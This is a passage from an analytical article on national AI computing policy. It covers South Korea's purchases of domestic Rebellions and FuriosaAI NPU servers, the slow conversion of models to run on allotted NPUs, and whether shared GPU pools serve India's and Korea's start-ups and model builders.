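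SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens of possible training text but only enough time and computing power to use half of it. Using all of it in 70 days would have taken about 500 more B200s, roughly a tenth of the government chips that were idle in September.

### Rebellions and FuriosaAI in service

Korean companies already rent out domestic chips, known in Korea as NPUs (neural processing units). KT Cloud and Gabia offer Rebellions' chips, and Samsung SDS offers FuriosaAI's RNGD. The government now wants to run a chatbot for civil servants on these chips, according to *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도* (한, 2026). It plans to buy 18 RNGD servers at 286 million won ($213,000) each and seven servers with Rebellions' Rebel100 at 700 million won ($522,000) each. The chatbot would use Korean models, including ones from SK Telecom's A.X family.

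Eight B300s cost about $320,000 without the rest of the server. An RNGD server would therefore have to produce roughly two-thirds as many tokens as eight B300s to match their purchase price per token, or somewhat less counting the rest of the Nvidia server. The Rebel100 server costs more than eight B300s, so it probably has to produce at least as many tokens, unless it saves a lot of electricity.

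The government expects NPUs to save power, but it is buying these servers partly to test that. Once the service is running, it plans to compare the NPUs' speed, reliability and cost with those of GPUs. SemiAnalysis's list of chips on InferenceX includes neither company's products, so buyers can't make the comparison there either.

Software seems to be slowing adoption. In a separate programme, the government allotted 201 NPUs to users in 2025. By October 2026, users were serving models on only 26 of them. They were still converting models to run on another 89 and tuning models on 37. None of the 105 NPUs allotted in 2026 had got past conversion. The figures don't include the reasons, and some users may have been slow. But they fit poorly with the claim by Rebellions' Marshall Choy that CUDA no longer matters in inference, because more of these chips would be in service if moving a model were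 easy.

### Is a shared pool enough?

A pool of GPUs is probably enough for most users, if it is reliable. Kate estimates that more than 60% of the start-ups applying for GPUs in India want them for inference, and another quarter of demand is for fine-tuning. These users can download an open model and adapt it. They need steady access to a few chips more than a national model or a Korean or Indian accelerator.

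Some critics think India is spending too much even on the pool. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that computing gets cheaper without public help, while nobody but the government will pay to collect text and speech in India's many languages. Computing does get cheaper over several years, but that is little help to a company that can't get chips this quarter. The argument about language data is stronger, and SK Telecom's data supports it. In the first stage of training, the company used 82% of the Korean web text it had collected but only 40% of the English, so more chips would have let it train on a lot more English text but not much more Korean.

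A state has better reasons to want its own models than to want its own chips. Training a model gives local engineers experience they can't get by downloading DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it lets them choose the data. The final run can also be affordable, as it was for A.X K2. Staying close to the leading models is harder, because a run like Kimi K3's needs 14 times as much computation as A.X K2's, and the next generation will need more.

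Such a project requires a pool that gives each team more chips. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that India should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on a few deserving teams. That would be unfair to small applicants, but none of them could train a leading model on an eight-chip server. South Korea has enough GPUs to supply both large projects and small applicants, since 512 chips are only 5% of the GPUs it bought with its 2025 budget.

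Domestic chips would matter most if the United States cut off exports. South Korea is better placed than India to design a replacement for Nvidia's chips, because SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. But 25 servers for a chatbot are a very small start, and Rebellions and FuriosaAI have yet to show that their chips can train a model like A.X K2. Korea also plans to connect its chips to Nvidia's systems through NVLink. This may help the chips sell, but it would leave them dependent on Nvidia's technology.
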